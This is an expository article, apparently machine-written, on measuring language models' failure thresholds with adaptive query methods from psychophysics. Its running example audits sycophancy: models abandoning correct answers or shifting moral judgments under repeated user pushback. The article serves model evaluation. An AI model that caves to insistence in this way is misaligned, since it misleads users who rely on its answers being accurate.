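# Finding AI Models' Behavioral Thresholds and Failure Boundaries with Few Queries

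## What is measured, and why queries are limited

A behavioral threshold of an AI model is the point on some scale, such as prompt length or the number of objections a user raises, at which the model's behavior changes with a stated probability. Auditors look for these thresholds to learn where a system stops being reliable. The methods for finding them with few queries come mostly from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to perception, and from Bayesian experimental design, a branch of statistics used to choose the measurements expected to be most informative. Psychologists needed these methods because human observers get tired, and auditors need them mostly because their money, time or access is limited.

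### One audit question

Suppose an auditor wants to know how many rounds of user pushback make a language model give up a correct answer. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) ran almost exactly this test in *Firm or Fickle?* They asked six models multiple-choice questions, kept the questions each model got right, and then sent the same objection round after round. The mildest objection was "Are you sure?" A separate language model checked each new answer against the correct one.

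A *query* in such an audit is one input to the model together with the scored answer. Here the input is a conversation in which a question is followed by some number of objections. That number is the *level*, the value the auditor varies. The *judge* is the person, program or model that scores the answer. The *threshold* is the level at which the model gives up its answer with a stated probability, often 50%. If the auditor also varies a second factor, such as how forcefully the user objects, each value of that factor has its own threshold. Together those thresholds form a *failure boundary*, which separates inputs with an acceptable probability of failure from those with an unacceptable one.

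Some published results are close to thresholds but are not thresholds themselves. *Firm or Fickle?* reports the average first round at which correctness changes, which is 6.84 for GPT-4o. This average depends on the value assigned to conversations in which nothing changes. The paper's formula uses one more than the number of rounds, while its text uses −1, and the two choices can give very different averages. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) avoids the problem by treating the first wrong answer as an event in time, as medical statisticians treat a relapse. Of its 140 test conversations with up to eight rounds of pushback, 88 ended in a wrong answer, at round 5.7 on average, so the 50% threshold for that mixture of models and questions lies within the eight rounds. The 50% threshold can be read directly from *One Battle After Another* (2025), a benchmark of instruction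 following in long dialogues. Half of the sessions had failed by around turn 15 for the top models and around turn 10 for the others.

These numbers depend on the test as well as the model. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) recorded the turn at which models first gave way in five-turn conversations. GPT-4o averaged 4.67 when it had a debating position to defend and 1.23 when the user was arguing for a stereotype. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) found that models followed the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often when an objection named a specific answer than when it only expressed doubt. Reply length can also change the result. In *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026), when the small open model Qwen3-4B had at most 96 tokens to respond to a challenge, pushback left its accuracy unchanged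 or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens, the model corrected 43% of its wrong answers, and pushback raised accuracy by 5.7 points. An auditor therefore has to fix the wording, the task and the reply length for a threshold in "rounds of pushback" to be meaningful.

The rules for judging answers must also be set. A program can compare letters on multiple-choice questions, but in free conversation somebody must decide whether "you raise a fair point, though most sources disagree" counts as giving in. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model that yields to insistence from one that revises its view after the user produces new evidence. It counts the first as a failure, along with a model that refuses to revise its view when the evidence is good. A judge that counts every change of answer as a failure would give a different threshold.

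### The psychometric function

Language models usually sample their replies, so the same query can come out differently twice. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 replies per item for this reason: a model that caves in 20% of draws looks perfectly firm to someone who only ever takes its single most likely reply. What an auditor estimates at each level is a probability, and the curve that gives this probability at every level is the *psychometric function*:

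$$P(x) = g + (1 - g - l)\,F(x; a, b)$$

Here $x$ is the level and $P(x)$ is the probability that the model gives up its correct answer. $F$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A common choice is the logistic curve, $F(x; a, b) = 1/(1 + e^{-b(x-a)})$. The parameter $a$ is the level at which $F$ equals one half, and $b$ sets how steep the rise is. When $b$ is large, the model goes from keeping its answer to giving it up within a round or so, rather than becoming gradually less reliable as it does when $b$ is small. *Bayesian inference for psychometric functions* (Kuss, Jäkel and Wichmann, 2005) reports that estimates of threshold and slope rarely differ much from one S-shaped curve to another.

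The other two parameters keep the curve away from 0 and 1. The *guess rate* $g$ is the probability of a positive response when the stimulus has no effect. The *lapse rate* $l$ is the probability of a negative response when the effect should be complete. Both names come from experiments on people. *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures* (Treutwein, 1995) describes one in which the observer had to say which of nine stimuli contained a brief interruption. Someone who sees nothing still picks the right one about one time in nine, and the guess rate was 9.4%. Lapses made 2.4% of answers wrong even when the interruptions were far longer than the threshold.

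For a language model under pushback, the guess rate is the chance that it changes its answer when asked again with no objection at all. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this by replaying each conversation with the user's objection deleted and every other byte unchanged. On part of their arithmetic set, Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped its earlier answer in 26% of these replays. An auditor without such a control would blame the pushback for changes that happen anyway. The lapse rate covers conversations in which the model holds out however long the user insists, along with those in which the judge misses a concession. (Kuss and colleagues define a lapse slightly differently, as a random answer that may happen to be right. If lapses in their sense have probability $\pi$, then $l = \pi(1 - g)$.)

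Take a made-up model with $g = 0.05$, $l = 0.10$, $a = 4$ rounds and $b = 1$. After two rounds, $F = 1/(1 + e^{2}) \approx 0.119$, so

$$P(2) = 0.05 + 0.85 \times 0.119 \approx 0.15.$$

After six rounds, $F \approx 0.881$ and $P(6) \approx 0.80$. The model abandons its answer in about 15% of two-round conversations and 80% of six-round ones. At $x = a = 4$, the probability is 0.475 rather than 0.5 because the guess and lapse rates are unequal. $P$ reaches 50% at about $x = 4.12$. The difference between this level and $a$ is small here, but it grows when the lapse rate is high, and if $l$ is above 0.5 there is no 50% threshold.

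The four parameters can be hard to tell apart. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, 52 conversations survived eight rounds. The lapse rate might be high, meaning that a fixed share of conversations never give way, or these conversations might have given way at round 12. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and only longer conversations could show which is right.

### Four audit goals

Auditors who want to "measure failures" may have quite different goals, and queries that work well for one goal can be nearly useless for another.

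Estimating an average failure rate requires a random sample of the inputs the auditor cares about. Picking hard cases inflates the average unless the auditor corrects for it afterwards. But a low average can hide the inputs on which the model does worst. Huang and Zhang asked models to judge short moral stories and then had the user state the opposite opinion. This shifted Claude Sonnet 5's judgments by 25.5 percentage points relative to the control across all 240 stories, and by 91.7 points on the ten stories where the model's repeated answers were most evenly split.

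Someone who only wants to know whether a model can fail at all should start with the inputs where failure seems most likely and stop at the first failure. If each query fails with probability $p$, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ independent queries is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. Reaching 95% takes 299 queries at $p = 1\%$ and 14 at $p = 20\%$. This search does not yield a failure rate, and it can rank models differently from their average rates. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), a set of 100 research-level mathematics questions, shows this difference with correct answers instead of failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct in 20% of 2,000 runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 15%, but Opus solved 44 questions at least once in 20 attempts and Gemini solved 40. If correct answers were counted as failures, Opus would have the lower average failure rate but more questions with at least one failure.

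To locate a threshold, the auditor needs queries at levels where the outcome is uncertain. If a model rarely fails in one-round conversations, running a thousand of them would measure its one-round failure rate very precisely but barely reduce the uncertainty about the threshold.

Mapping a boundary takes more queries than the other goals. When two factors vary, the single threshold becomes a curve, as Treutwein notes for human vision, and a procedure has to follow that curve. Eight levels of each factor make 64 combinations, and 20 queries per combination make 1,280 queries. A third factor with eight levels raises the total to 10,240.

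### Repeating fixed levels

The oldest systematic way to estimate a psychometric function is the *method of constant stimuli*, which the physicist Gustav Fechner described in 1860. The experimenter chooses several levels in advance, presents each many times, and fits a curve to the proportions of positive responses. In the pushback audit, this might mean 20 conversations at each of eight levels, from one round to eight, for a total of 160 queries.

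If the true probability at a level is $p$ and the auditor makes $n$ queries there, the observed proportion has binomial variance $p(1-p)/n$. With $p$ near one half and $n = 20$, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many queries. The fitted curve gives more precise estimates than any single level because it pools the data from all of them, but psychologists still typically collect between 50 and 1,000 trials per curve, according to Kuss and colleagues.

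Many of those trials yield little information about the threshold because they present the stimulus far from it. Treutwein lists this among the deficits of the classical methods. In the made-up model above, if the other three parameters are known, the information one query gives about $a$ is the squared rate at which $P$ changes with $a$, divided by $P(1-P)$. This is 0.181 at four rounds and 0.0022 at eight, so one four-round conversation gives the auditor as much information about $a$ as about 80 eight-round conversations. The eight-round conversations are also the longest and therefore the most expensive.

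Adaptive methods try to save these queries by choosing each level based on earlier answers, using either a simple up-or-down rule (a *staircase*) or a Bayesian calculation. However, the fixed design of constant stimuli lets an auditor send all 160 queries at once, and its queries far from threshold provide the information needed to estimate the guess and lapse rates. Kuss and colleagues advise against estimating a whole curve from trials that an adaptive method has placed to find a single point. The fixed design is the baseline that an adaptive method has to beat, and it may be good enough for an auditor with plenty of cheap queries.

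### Where the limits come from

Some auditors can make so many queries that they don't need a staircase procedure. Huang and Zhang, for example, ran about 760,000 replays on eleven commercial models, each a single short request with an answer in a fixed format.

Queries take more computation when the interaction is longer. A conversation with $x$ rounds of pushback requires $x + 1$ replies from the model, so the 160 queries in the fixed design above take 880 replies, and the model must process a longer transcript for each successive reply. The FIGS benchmark has 500 scenarios with five user messages each. Testing one model on all of them takes 2,500 replies, 2,500 messages from a second model that plays the user, and 2,000 readings by a third model that judges each transcript in four passes. This produces only one conversation per scenario, which isn't enough to estimate a probability for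 any of them. A single query can take hours when it is an agent's attempt at a long task with tools and many intermediate steps.

Human scoring is even scarcer. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, one free-form experiment produced 2,252 replies for a model to judge. Four people labeled 48 replies to check that judge. Its agreement with their majority was 0.70 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while agreement between pairs of the people averaged 0.63. That is decent evidence that the judge is reliable, but 48 is also fairly typical of how many answers people score when a study has thousands.

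Other limits apply regardless of budget. Providers cap how many requests a customer may send per minute or per day, and an outsider who wants to test a model before its release depends on the developer for access. The clearest official terms in the United States date from June 2026. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the federal government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners. That release may come well before the public one. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on their cyber capabilities, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. An unsigned draft had set the window at 90 days,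 according to the IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

The rules on what an evaluator may do within the 30 days are not public. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wrote in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration had reportedly finalized the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers and who has access to it among the unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare. The order itself sets no query budget or rate limit. If an evaluator gets the full 30 days, each agent run takes two hours, and the developer allows ten runs at a time around the clock, the evaluator can complete 3,600 runs. Even under these generous assumptions, that is enough to map only two failure boundaries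 with the 1,280-query grid above.

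## Adaptive rules for finding a threshold

### The simple staircase

The up-down staircase is the simplest adaptive method. In the pushback audit, the auditor picks a starting number of rounds, runs one conversation of that length and notes whether the model abandoned its correct answer. The next conversation is one round shorter if it did and one round longer if it didn't. Each conversation starts without the earlier ones in the model's context.

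Suppose the auditor starts at seven rounds. The model gives way at seven, six and five rounds and holds out at four, so the staircase turns and goes back up to five. The model then gives way at five and four, holds out at three and four, gives way at five, holds out at four and gives way at five. After these eleven conversations, the staircase has turned six times, at 4, 5, 3, 5, 4 and 5 rounds. The average of these turning points, 4.33 rounds, is the estimate of the 50% threshold. The eleven conversations took 63 replies from the model, compared with 880 for the fixed design of 160 queries, but the estimate is much rougher.

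Levitt's *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics* (1971), the standard reference on staircases, recommends continuing until there are at least six or eight turning points, then averaging an even number of them. In the simulations it cites, this average was more efficient than fitting a curve by maximum likelihood in experiments with fewer than 30 trials, provided the psychometric function was roughly symmetric around its midpoint.

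The staircase hovers around the 50% point because the steps up and down have the same size, $\delta$. At level $x$ the model gives way with probability $P(x)$, so the expected move is

$$-\delta\,P(x) + \delta\,(1 - P(x)) = \delta\,(1 - 2P(x)).$$

This is zero when $P(x) = 0.5$, positive below the threshold, and negative above it. In the made-up model from the previous section, the staircase goes down 80% of the time from six rounds and up 85% of the time from two rounds.

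This argument doesn't depend on the exact shape of the curve. Levitt lists four assumptions that experimenters usually make: the curve rises steadily, it doesn't change during the test, it follows a particular formula, and each response is independent of the earlier ones. He thinks a staircase needs only the first. If the threshold drifts slowly, the staircase follows it, and the turning points show the change.

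Steps that are too large put many queries far from the threshold, and steps that are too small waste queries on reaching it. Treutwein cites a result by Dixon and Mood that the best fixed step is between 0.5 and 2.4 standard deviations of the S-shaped curve. For the made-up model, one standard deviation is about 1.7 rounds, so the range is 0.85 to 4.1 rounds, and a one-round step is near its lower end. An auditor with no estimate of the slope should start with large steps and shrink them. In the version Levitt discusses, the step on trial $n$ is proportional to $1/n$. Starting with a step twice the optimum then loses 25% of the efficiency, while starting with half the optimum loses nearly all of it.

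One weakness of staircases is that human subjects notice the rule and adjust their answers to it. This shouldn't affect a language model queried in separate conversations, unless the system being audited carries memory from one conversation to the next.

### Targets other than 50%

Auditors often care about a failure probability lower than one half. A company deploying a model would want to know how much pressure makes it fail 15% of the time, and knowing how much makes it fail half the time is of little use. In other experiments, the 50% point isn't a useful threshold at all. For instance, random guessing between two options is already correct 50% of the time.

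Levitt solved this by changing how many answers it takes to move. Under the two-down one-up rule, the experimenter lowers the level after two positive responses in a row and raises it after any negative one. Let $p$ be the probability of a positive response at the current level, with responses independent. Starting with a clean count at that level, there are three ways to leave it:

- two positives, with probability $p^2$, which moves the level down
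- a positive and then a negative, with probability $p(1-p)$, which moves it up
- an immediate negative, with probability $1-p$, which also moves it up

The two upward cases add up to $p(1-p) + (1-p) = 1 - p^2$. The staircase has no tendency to go either way when $p^2 = 1 - p^2$, so $p^2 = 0.5$ and $p = \sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.707$. It settles around the level with 70.7% positive responses. The same reasoning gives the other common rules:

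| Lower the level after | Raise the level after | Balance | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 positive | 1 negative | $p = 0.5$ | 50% |
| 2 positives in a row | 1 negative | $p^2 = 0.5$ | 70.7% |
| 3 positives in a row | 1 negative | $p^3 = 0.5$ | 79.4% |
| 4 positives in a row | 1 negative | $p^4 = 0.5$ | 84.1% |
| 1 positive | 2 negatives in a row | $(1-p)^2 = 0.5$ | 29.3% |
| 1 positive | 4 negatives in a row | $(1-p)^4 = 0.5$ | 15.9% |

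If failures count as the positive responses, the last rule suits the company above. In the made-up model, it would settle around 2.1 rounds of pushback, below the 50% threshold of 4.1. But tracking rare failures this way takes many conversations. A target failure rate of about 5% requires 14 conversations in a row without a failure before each step up, because $0.95^{14}$ is close to one half.

Two other rules reach any target without counting. Treutwein describes one by Kaernbach, in which the steps up and down have different sizes. For the staircase to balance at a target probability $\phi$, the upward step must be $\phi/(1-\phi)$ times the downward one, so a 75% target needs upward steps three times as large. The other is stochastic approximation, which the statisticians Robbins and Monro published in 1951:

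$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \frac{c}{n}\,(z_n - \phi)$$

Here $z_n$ is 1 for a positive response and 0 for a negative one, and $c$ sets the size of the first step. The sequence converges to the target level if the curve is strictly increasing. Treutwein was puzzled that practising psychophysicists had ignored this method for four decades. Both rules need a finely graded scale, so they suit prompt length better than the number of rounds of pushback.

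Staircases can also measure how gradual a change is. Levitt ran two staircases at once, mixed at random, with one aimed at 15.9% and the other at 84.1%. For a cumulative normal curve, half the distance between these two points is the standard deviation. Five listeners judged whether a voice came from the left or the right as he varied the delay between their ears. The estimated standard deviation averaged 13.5 microseconds, with about 76 trials per test. Aiming at 29.3% and 70.7% instead took about 60 trials and gave an average of 13.9 microseconds, but the error variance was about 40% higher after adjusting for the number of trials.

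### Using every answer

In a staircase, the next level to test depends only on the last answer or the last few. If the model gave way in nine of ten conversations at six rounds and then held out once, a simple staircase would still move up to seven. Bayesian methods base the choice on all the answers so far. The auditor lists the possible thresholds, gives each a probability, and updates those probabilities after every query. The probabilities are called the *prior* before the first query and the *posterior* after it.

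Bayes' rule gives the update. If $T$ is a possible threshold, $x_n$ the level of query $n$ and $r_n$ the response, then

$$p_n(T) \propto p_{n-1}(T) \times \Pr(r_n \mid x_n, T).$$

The last factor comes from the psychometric function. If the model gave way at $x_n$, the factor is the probability of giving way there when the threshold is $T$, and if the model held out, it is one minus that probability. After multiplying, the auditor rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

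Suppose a model's threshold is equally likely to be any whole number of rounds of pushback from 1 to 9. The model gives way when the number of rounds reaches its threshold and holds out below it, except that in either case it does the opposite 5% of the time. (This is a psychometric function with a vertical rise and guess and lapse rates of 0.05.) The auditor tries five rounds, and the model holds out. The probability of this result is 0.05 for each threshold from 1 to 5 and 0.95 for each threshold from 6 to 9. These nine values sum to $5 \times 0.05 + 4 \times 0.95 = 4.05$, so each threshold from 1 to 5 now has a probability of $0.05/4.05 \approx 1.2\%$, and each from 6 to 9 has a probability of $0.95/4.05 \approx 23.5\%$.

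Next the auditor tries seven rounds, and the model gives way. The weights for thresholds up to 7 are multiplied by 0.95 and those for 8 and 9 by 0.05:

| Possible threshold | Before any query | After holding out at 5 | After giving way at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, each | 11.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| 6 and 7, each | 11.1% | 23.5% | 42.2% |
| 8 and 9, each | 11.1% | 23.5% | 2.2% |

After two answers, two of the nine thresholds hold 84% of the probability. The second answer made the low thresholds slightly more likely, because a model with a threshold of 3 would also give way at seven rounds, and its first answer could have been one of the 5% of errors. A staircase provides no way to reassess an earlier answer like this.

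QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, applies this update to a smooth curve whose only unknown is the threshold. The experimenter fixes the slope, guess rate and lapse rate in advance and starts from a bell-shaped prior over the logarithm of the threshold. QUEST places each trial at the *mode*, the currently most probable threshold. *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method* (King-Smith et al., 1994) lists the method's assumptions: the curve has the same shape wherever it sits on the log scale, the threshold stays constant from trial to trial, and the trials are independent.

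King-Smith and colleagues then asked whether the mode is the best place for the next trial. They calculated the result of every possible sequence of answers (256 for eight yes-no trials), so their comparisons contain no sampling noise. After eight trials, the standard deviation was 0.152 log units with trials placed at the mode and 0.110 with trials placed at the mean of the posterior, a variant that became known as ZEST. When the task was to choose between two options, 11 trials at the mean gave a more accurate threshold than 20 at the mode. In the nine-threshold example, the mean is 7.2 after the first answer and 6.2 after the second, so ZEST would choose seven rounds and then six.

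A bad prior usually did little damage. When the real thresholds were moved up tenfold and the prior was left unchanged, the search typically needed less than one extra trial. The error can be larger when the prior makes the real threshold very improbable. After eight trials with a related method, estimates of a threshold at the bottom of the range were nearly six times too high on average. An auditor who builds a prior from last year's models could similarly overestimate the threshold of a far more fragile new model, at least in a very short audit.

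Wrong values for the fixed parameters can be more serious. Treutwein reports that moderate errors in the slope barely affect the threshold estimate but do affect when to stop. Many experimenters end a session once the posterior is narrow enough, and it narrows too soon if they assume too steep a curve. He advises assuming a slope that is a little too shallow and tuning the stopping rule so that a session takes about 20 trials in a yes-no task or 50 in a choice between two options. Lapses are harder to deal with. Treutwein cites simulations by Swanson and Birch with lapse rates up to 15%, in which methods that ignored lapses gave unacceptably biased thresholds when lapses were common. A lapse rate of 1 or 2% is typical for people but would be a risky assumption for a language model, given how many conversations outlasted the pushback in *Time-To-Inconsistency*.

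### How much a query is expected to tell

ZEST's choice of the mean works well, but it is a rule of thumb. A more principled approach is to calculate how much each possible query would reduce the auditor's uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H = -\sum_T p(T)\,\log_2 p(T),$$

which is 0 bits when one threshold is certain and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits for nine equally likely ones. The *expected information gain* of a query is the entropy now minus the average entropy after the answer, weighting each answer by its probability. Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that statisticians judge any experiment by this quantity, and it became a foundation of Bayesian experimental design. In that framework, a query is a very small experiment, and the level is the part of its design that the auditor controls.

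An equivalent formula is easier to compute. Barthelmé and Mamassian (2008), in *A flexible Bayesian method for adaptive measurement in psychophysics*, write it with the entropy of a single yes-no answer, $h(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$:

$$\text{gain}(x) = h\big(\overline{P}(x)\big) - \overline{h\big(P(x)\big)}$$

The bars denote averages over the posterior. The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the auditor. The second measures how unpredictable it would remain if the auditor knew the true threshold. Subtracting the second term removes the unpredictability that comes from the model being erratic, which provides no information about the threshold.

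In the nine-threshold example the second term is always $h(0.05) \approx 0.286$, since 5% of answers are wrong at every level. At five rounds, the model should give way if its threshold is one of the five from 1 to 5. The overall probability of giving way is therefore

$$\tfrac{5}{9} \times 0.95 + \tfrac{4}{9} \times 0.05 = 0.55,$$

and the gain is $h(0.55) - 0.286 = 0.993 - 0.286 \approx 0.71$ bits. At one round, only a threshold of 1 predicts giving way. The probability is 0.15, and the gain is $0.610 - 0.286 \approx 0.32$ bits. A query at nine rounds has a gain of zero, as every threshold on the list predicts the same thing. Four rounds would be exactly as good as five.

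After the model has held out at five rounds, the best next query is at seven, with an expected gain of 0.71 bits. Repeating the query at five has an expected gain of only 0.20 bits. If the model gave way on that repeat, the two answers would cancel exactly, and the auditor would again have nine equally likely thresholds. A single answer can therefore increase the uncertainty, although the expected gain is never negative.

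The actual gains also differ from the expected ones. The entropy fell by 0.82 bits when the model held out at five rounds, but by only 0.45 when it gave way at seven, because that answer left some doubt about the previous one. If the model had also held out at seven, the entropy would have fallen by 1.00 bits.

### Psi, psi-marginal and QUEST+

The Psi method, which Kontsevich and Tyler published in 1999, uses expected information gain to estimate the threshold and the slope together. The posterior is a grid with a probability for each combination of the two. For each available level, a program calculates how likely the model is to give way, what the grid would look like if it did or didn't, and how much entropy would remain on average. The program then queries the level with the lowest expected entropy. Barthelmé and Mamassian worked on speeding up this calculation so that people wouldn't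 have to wait between trials. With a language model, the query usually takes longer than the calculation.

Estimating the slope requires queries away from the threshold, where the model gives way about half the time whether its curve is steep or shallow. According to Levitt, the best places to measure the slope of a cumulative normal curve are 1.57 standard deviations to either side of the midpoint, or about 1.3 and 6.7 rounds in the made-up model. Queries one standard deviation from the midpoint are a good compromise, giving roughly 70% of the best possible precision for both the threshold and the slope.

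Measuring a slope takes far more queries than measuring a threshold, even when the queries are well placed. Tanner (2005), in *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain*, simulated a more flexible method of the same kind and found that comparable accuracy took about 30 trials for the threshold and about 500 for the slope. If each trial is a conversation averaging four rounds of pushback, 30 trials need 150 replies and 500 need 2,500. An auditor with a small budget may therefore learn where a model starts to give way but not whether the change is sudden or gradual.

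If the lapse rate is also unknown, a method designed to reduce all uncertainty may use queries at very high levels, where lapses show up best, even when nobody is interested in the lapse rate itself. Prins addressed this in 2013 with the psi-marginal method. The Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method* explains that the experimenter can estimate each of the four parameters, fix it, or treat it as a *nuisance parameter*. A nuisance parameter is unknown, but learning about it counts only as far as it helps with the parameters of interest. The program does this by summing the posterior over the nuisance parameters before it calculates the entropy.

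A variation of the nine-threshold example shows the difference: the lapse rate is either 5% or 45%, with equal probability, and everything else stays the same. A first query at nine rounds would bring 0.17 bits about the lapse rate and none about the threshold, so it has some value if the auditor wants to know both but none if the lapse rate is a nuisance parameter. Once the model has held out at five rounds, the same query would bring about 0.016 bits about the threshold, because learning about the lapse rate helps the auditor judge whether that answer was a lapse. This is still very little, so psi-marginal would keep querying near the threshold.

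Watson's *QUEST+* (2017) extends this approach to any number of stimulus dimensions, unknown parameters and possible outcomes. For example, an auditor could vary both the number of rounds and how forcefully the user objects, and the judge could report whether the model held its answer, hedged or gave it up. The posterior is again a grid, and the next query is the one expected to leave it with the lowest entropy. But the grid grows quickly as parameters are added. Twenty thresholds, ten slopes and five lapse rates make 1,000 combinations, and a fourth parameter with ten values raises that to 10,000. With more unknowns, the estimates also usually take more queries to settle.

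An auditor who only wants a threshold may not need to estimate the slope and lapse rate too. Tanner found that treating a parameter as a nuisance can give more accurate results than fixing it at a guess. Yet *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* (2020), a study of human depth perception, found in simulations that ZEST with a well-chosen fixed slope generally had less bias and higher precision than five methods based on Psi, psi-marginal and a two-parameter ZEST. The two findings are compatible because the good fixed slope came from data on many people. It was also somewhat shallower than the typical slope, in line with Treutwein's advice. An auditor who has already measured dozens of similar models on the same task might have such data. For a new task, the auditor can only guess, so it is safer to let the slope and lapse rate vary.

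### Planning more than one query ahead

All these methods choose the query that looks best for the next step, but a different query might leave less uncertainty at the end of the audit. Finding the best query for the whole audit means checking every possible sequence of levels and answers. With nine levels and two possible answers, there are 18 sequences for one query, 324 for two and about 3.6 trillion for ten. Barthelmé and Mamassian call the full calculation intractable.

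Planning only one trial ahead seems to lose little. King-Smith and colleagues compared planning one trial ahead with planning two, using the variance of the threshold instead of its entropy. After 16 trials, planning two ahead had saved the equivalent of 0.03 trials in the yes-no task and 0.4 trials in the choice between two options. At around eight trials of the two-option task, placing each trial at the mean, with a tuned definition of the threshold, did slightly better than planning two ahead.

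These tests had only one unknown, so a query that narrowed down the threshold also made the next query more useful. That needn't hold with several unknowns. In the example with the uncertain lapse rate, planning one step ahead assigns no value to a first query at nine rounds, although its answer would help to interpret later ones. When each query is an agent run lasting hours, an auditor can easily spare the time to compute two or three steps ahead, but the evidence gives little reason to expect much benefit from this if the threshold is the only unknown.

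### What happens when the assumed curve is wrong

Unlike staircases, QUEST, Psi and QUEST+ require a formula for the psychometric function. In *Model Based or Model Free?*, Audiffren and Bresciani (2022) tested how much this matters by simulating five procedures on curves that did and did not fit the formulas. The procedures were a staircase, Psi, QUEST+, a Gaussian-process method (which fits a flexible smooth curve) and Dichotomous Optimistic Search (DOS). DOS, which Audiffren developed, assumes only that the curve is fairly smooth near the threshold.

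The simulated observers had four kinds of curve, each in a steep and a flat version. Two were the standard logistic and Weibull curves. The third, a beta curve, rises sharply at both ends of the scale and slowly in between, and the fourth has a kink in the middle. The levels ran from 0 to 1, and the lapse rate was 2%. The yes-no setting had a guess rate of zero and a target of 50%, and the two-option setting had a guess rate of 50% and a target of 70.7%. Each procedure had 50, 100 or 200 trials, and every simulation ran 100 times.

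They measured three things. Bias is how far the estimates are from the true threshold on average, and spread is how much they vary from run to run. The third measure, regret, is the difference between the target probability and the true probability at the level the procedure picked. A regret of 0.10 means that the level reported as the 50% threshold might really have a 40% or 60% probability of a positive response. These are the averages over all the curves:

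| | DOS | Staircase | Psi | QUEST+ | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, yes-no, 50 trials | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.118 | 0.078 | 0.087 |
| Bias, yes-no, 200 trials | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.044 |
| Spread, yes-no, 200 trials | 0.053 | 0.075 | 0.029 | 0.073 | 0.058 |
| Regret, yes-no, 200 trials | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.141 | 0.087 | 0.065 |
| Regret, two options, 200 trials | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.078 |

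The Psi results in the yes-no setting are the most worrying for an auditor. Going from 50 to 200 trials cut the spread of the estimates from 0.080 to 0.029 but left the bias unchanged. Someone who ran the audit twice and got nearly the same wrong threshold both times would be falsely reassured. The staircase had little bias from the start, but it hardly improved after 50 trials, with its regret falling only from 0.087 to 0.085.

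Psi's averages were poor mainly because of its results on the beta and kinked curves. On the logistic curve in the yes-no setting, it was among the best methods. QUEST+ was more consistent across curves, and in the two-option setting it had the lowest bias on the logistic and Weibull curves. Whether the overall ranking holds in practice therefore depends on how often real curves resemble the unusual beta and kinked ones, which made up half of the simulations. If nearly all real curves were logistic, the averages would understate how well Psi performs.

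There are other reasons not to treat the table as a ranking of the methods. Audiffren invented the method that came out ahead. The authors also left the Gaussian-process method untuned, to represent an experimenter who knows little about the curve. They scored the methods only on their threshold estimates, although Psi and QUEST+ also estimate the slope. They recommend the staircase or DOS for finding a threshold without strong prior knowledge of the curve, and Bayesian methods for estimating a whole curve or working in several dimensions.

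That recommendation seems right for a first audit of a language model, when nobody knows the shape of the curve. An auditor who prefers Psi for its slope estimates can use part of the query budget to test a few fixed levels across the whole range. If the fitted curve predicts an 80% failure rate at some level and the model fails in only 40% of a few dozen conversations there, the formula is probably wrong.

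## How many queries are needed, and when adaptive choice saves none

### Ordered levels and unrelated cases

Suppose a model always answers correctly on prompts up to some length and always fails on longer ones. An auditor looking for the breaking point among 1,000 lengths can test length 500 first. The result shows which half of the range contains the breaking point, and the auditor can then test the middle of that half and keep halving the range. This method, called binary search, takes about $\log_2 n$ queries for $n$ lengths, or about 10 for 1,000 lengths and 20 for a million.

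Now replace the lengths with 1,000 unrelated cases, exactly one of which makes the model fail. A query rules out only the case it tests. Whatever order the auditor chooses, the failing case is equally likely to come first, second or last, so the average number of queries needed to hit it is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + n}{n} = \frac{n+1}{2},$$

or about 500. Choosing adaptively can't improve on this, because until the search ends every answer is the same ("no failure") and the auditor could have written down the whole order in advance. In terms of information, the first query on the ordered scale brings 1 bit, and the first query among the unrelated cases brings 0.011 bits.

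If some cases look more likely to fail than others, testing those first helps. But the auditor has this information before the audit starts, so a fixed list in that order works as well as an adaptive method. Fewer queries are also needed when more cases fail. If $k$ of $n$ cases fail and they are scattered at random, finding the first takes $(n+1)/(k+1)$ queries on average, which is 91 when 10 of 1,000 cases fail.

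### Searching with noisy answers

Random answers make the ordered search longer. In the simplest version, every answer is wrong with the same probability $p$, as in the nine-threshold example. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, proved that for large $n$ the number of queries that is both necessary and sufficient is approximately

$$(1-\delta)\,\frac{\log_2 n}{I(p)} + \frac{2\log_2(1/\delta)}{(1-2p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{p}}.$$

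Here $\delta$ is the chance the auditor is willing to take of ending at the wrong level, and $I(p) = 1 - h(p)$ is the number of bits in one answer, with $h$ the entropy of a yes-no answer as before. Roughly, the first term covers finding the level and the second covers confirming it. With 1,000 levels and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 21 queries if 10% of answers are wrong and about 400 if 40% are wrong.

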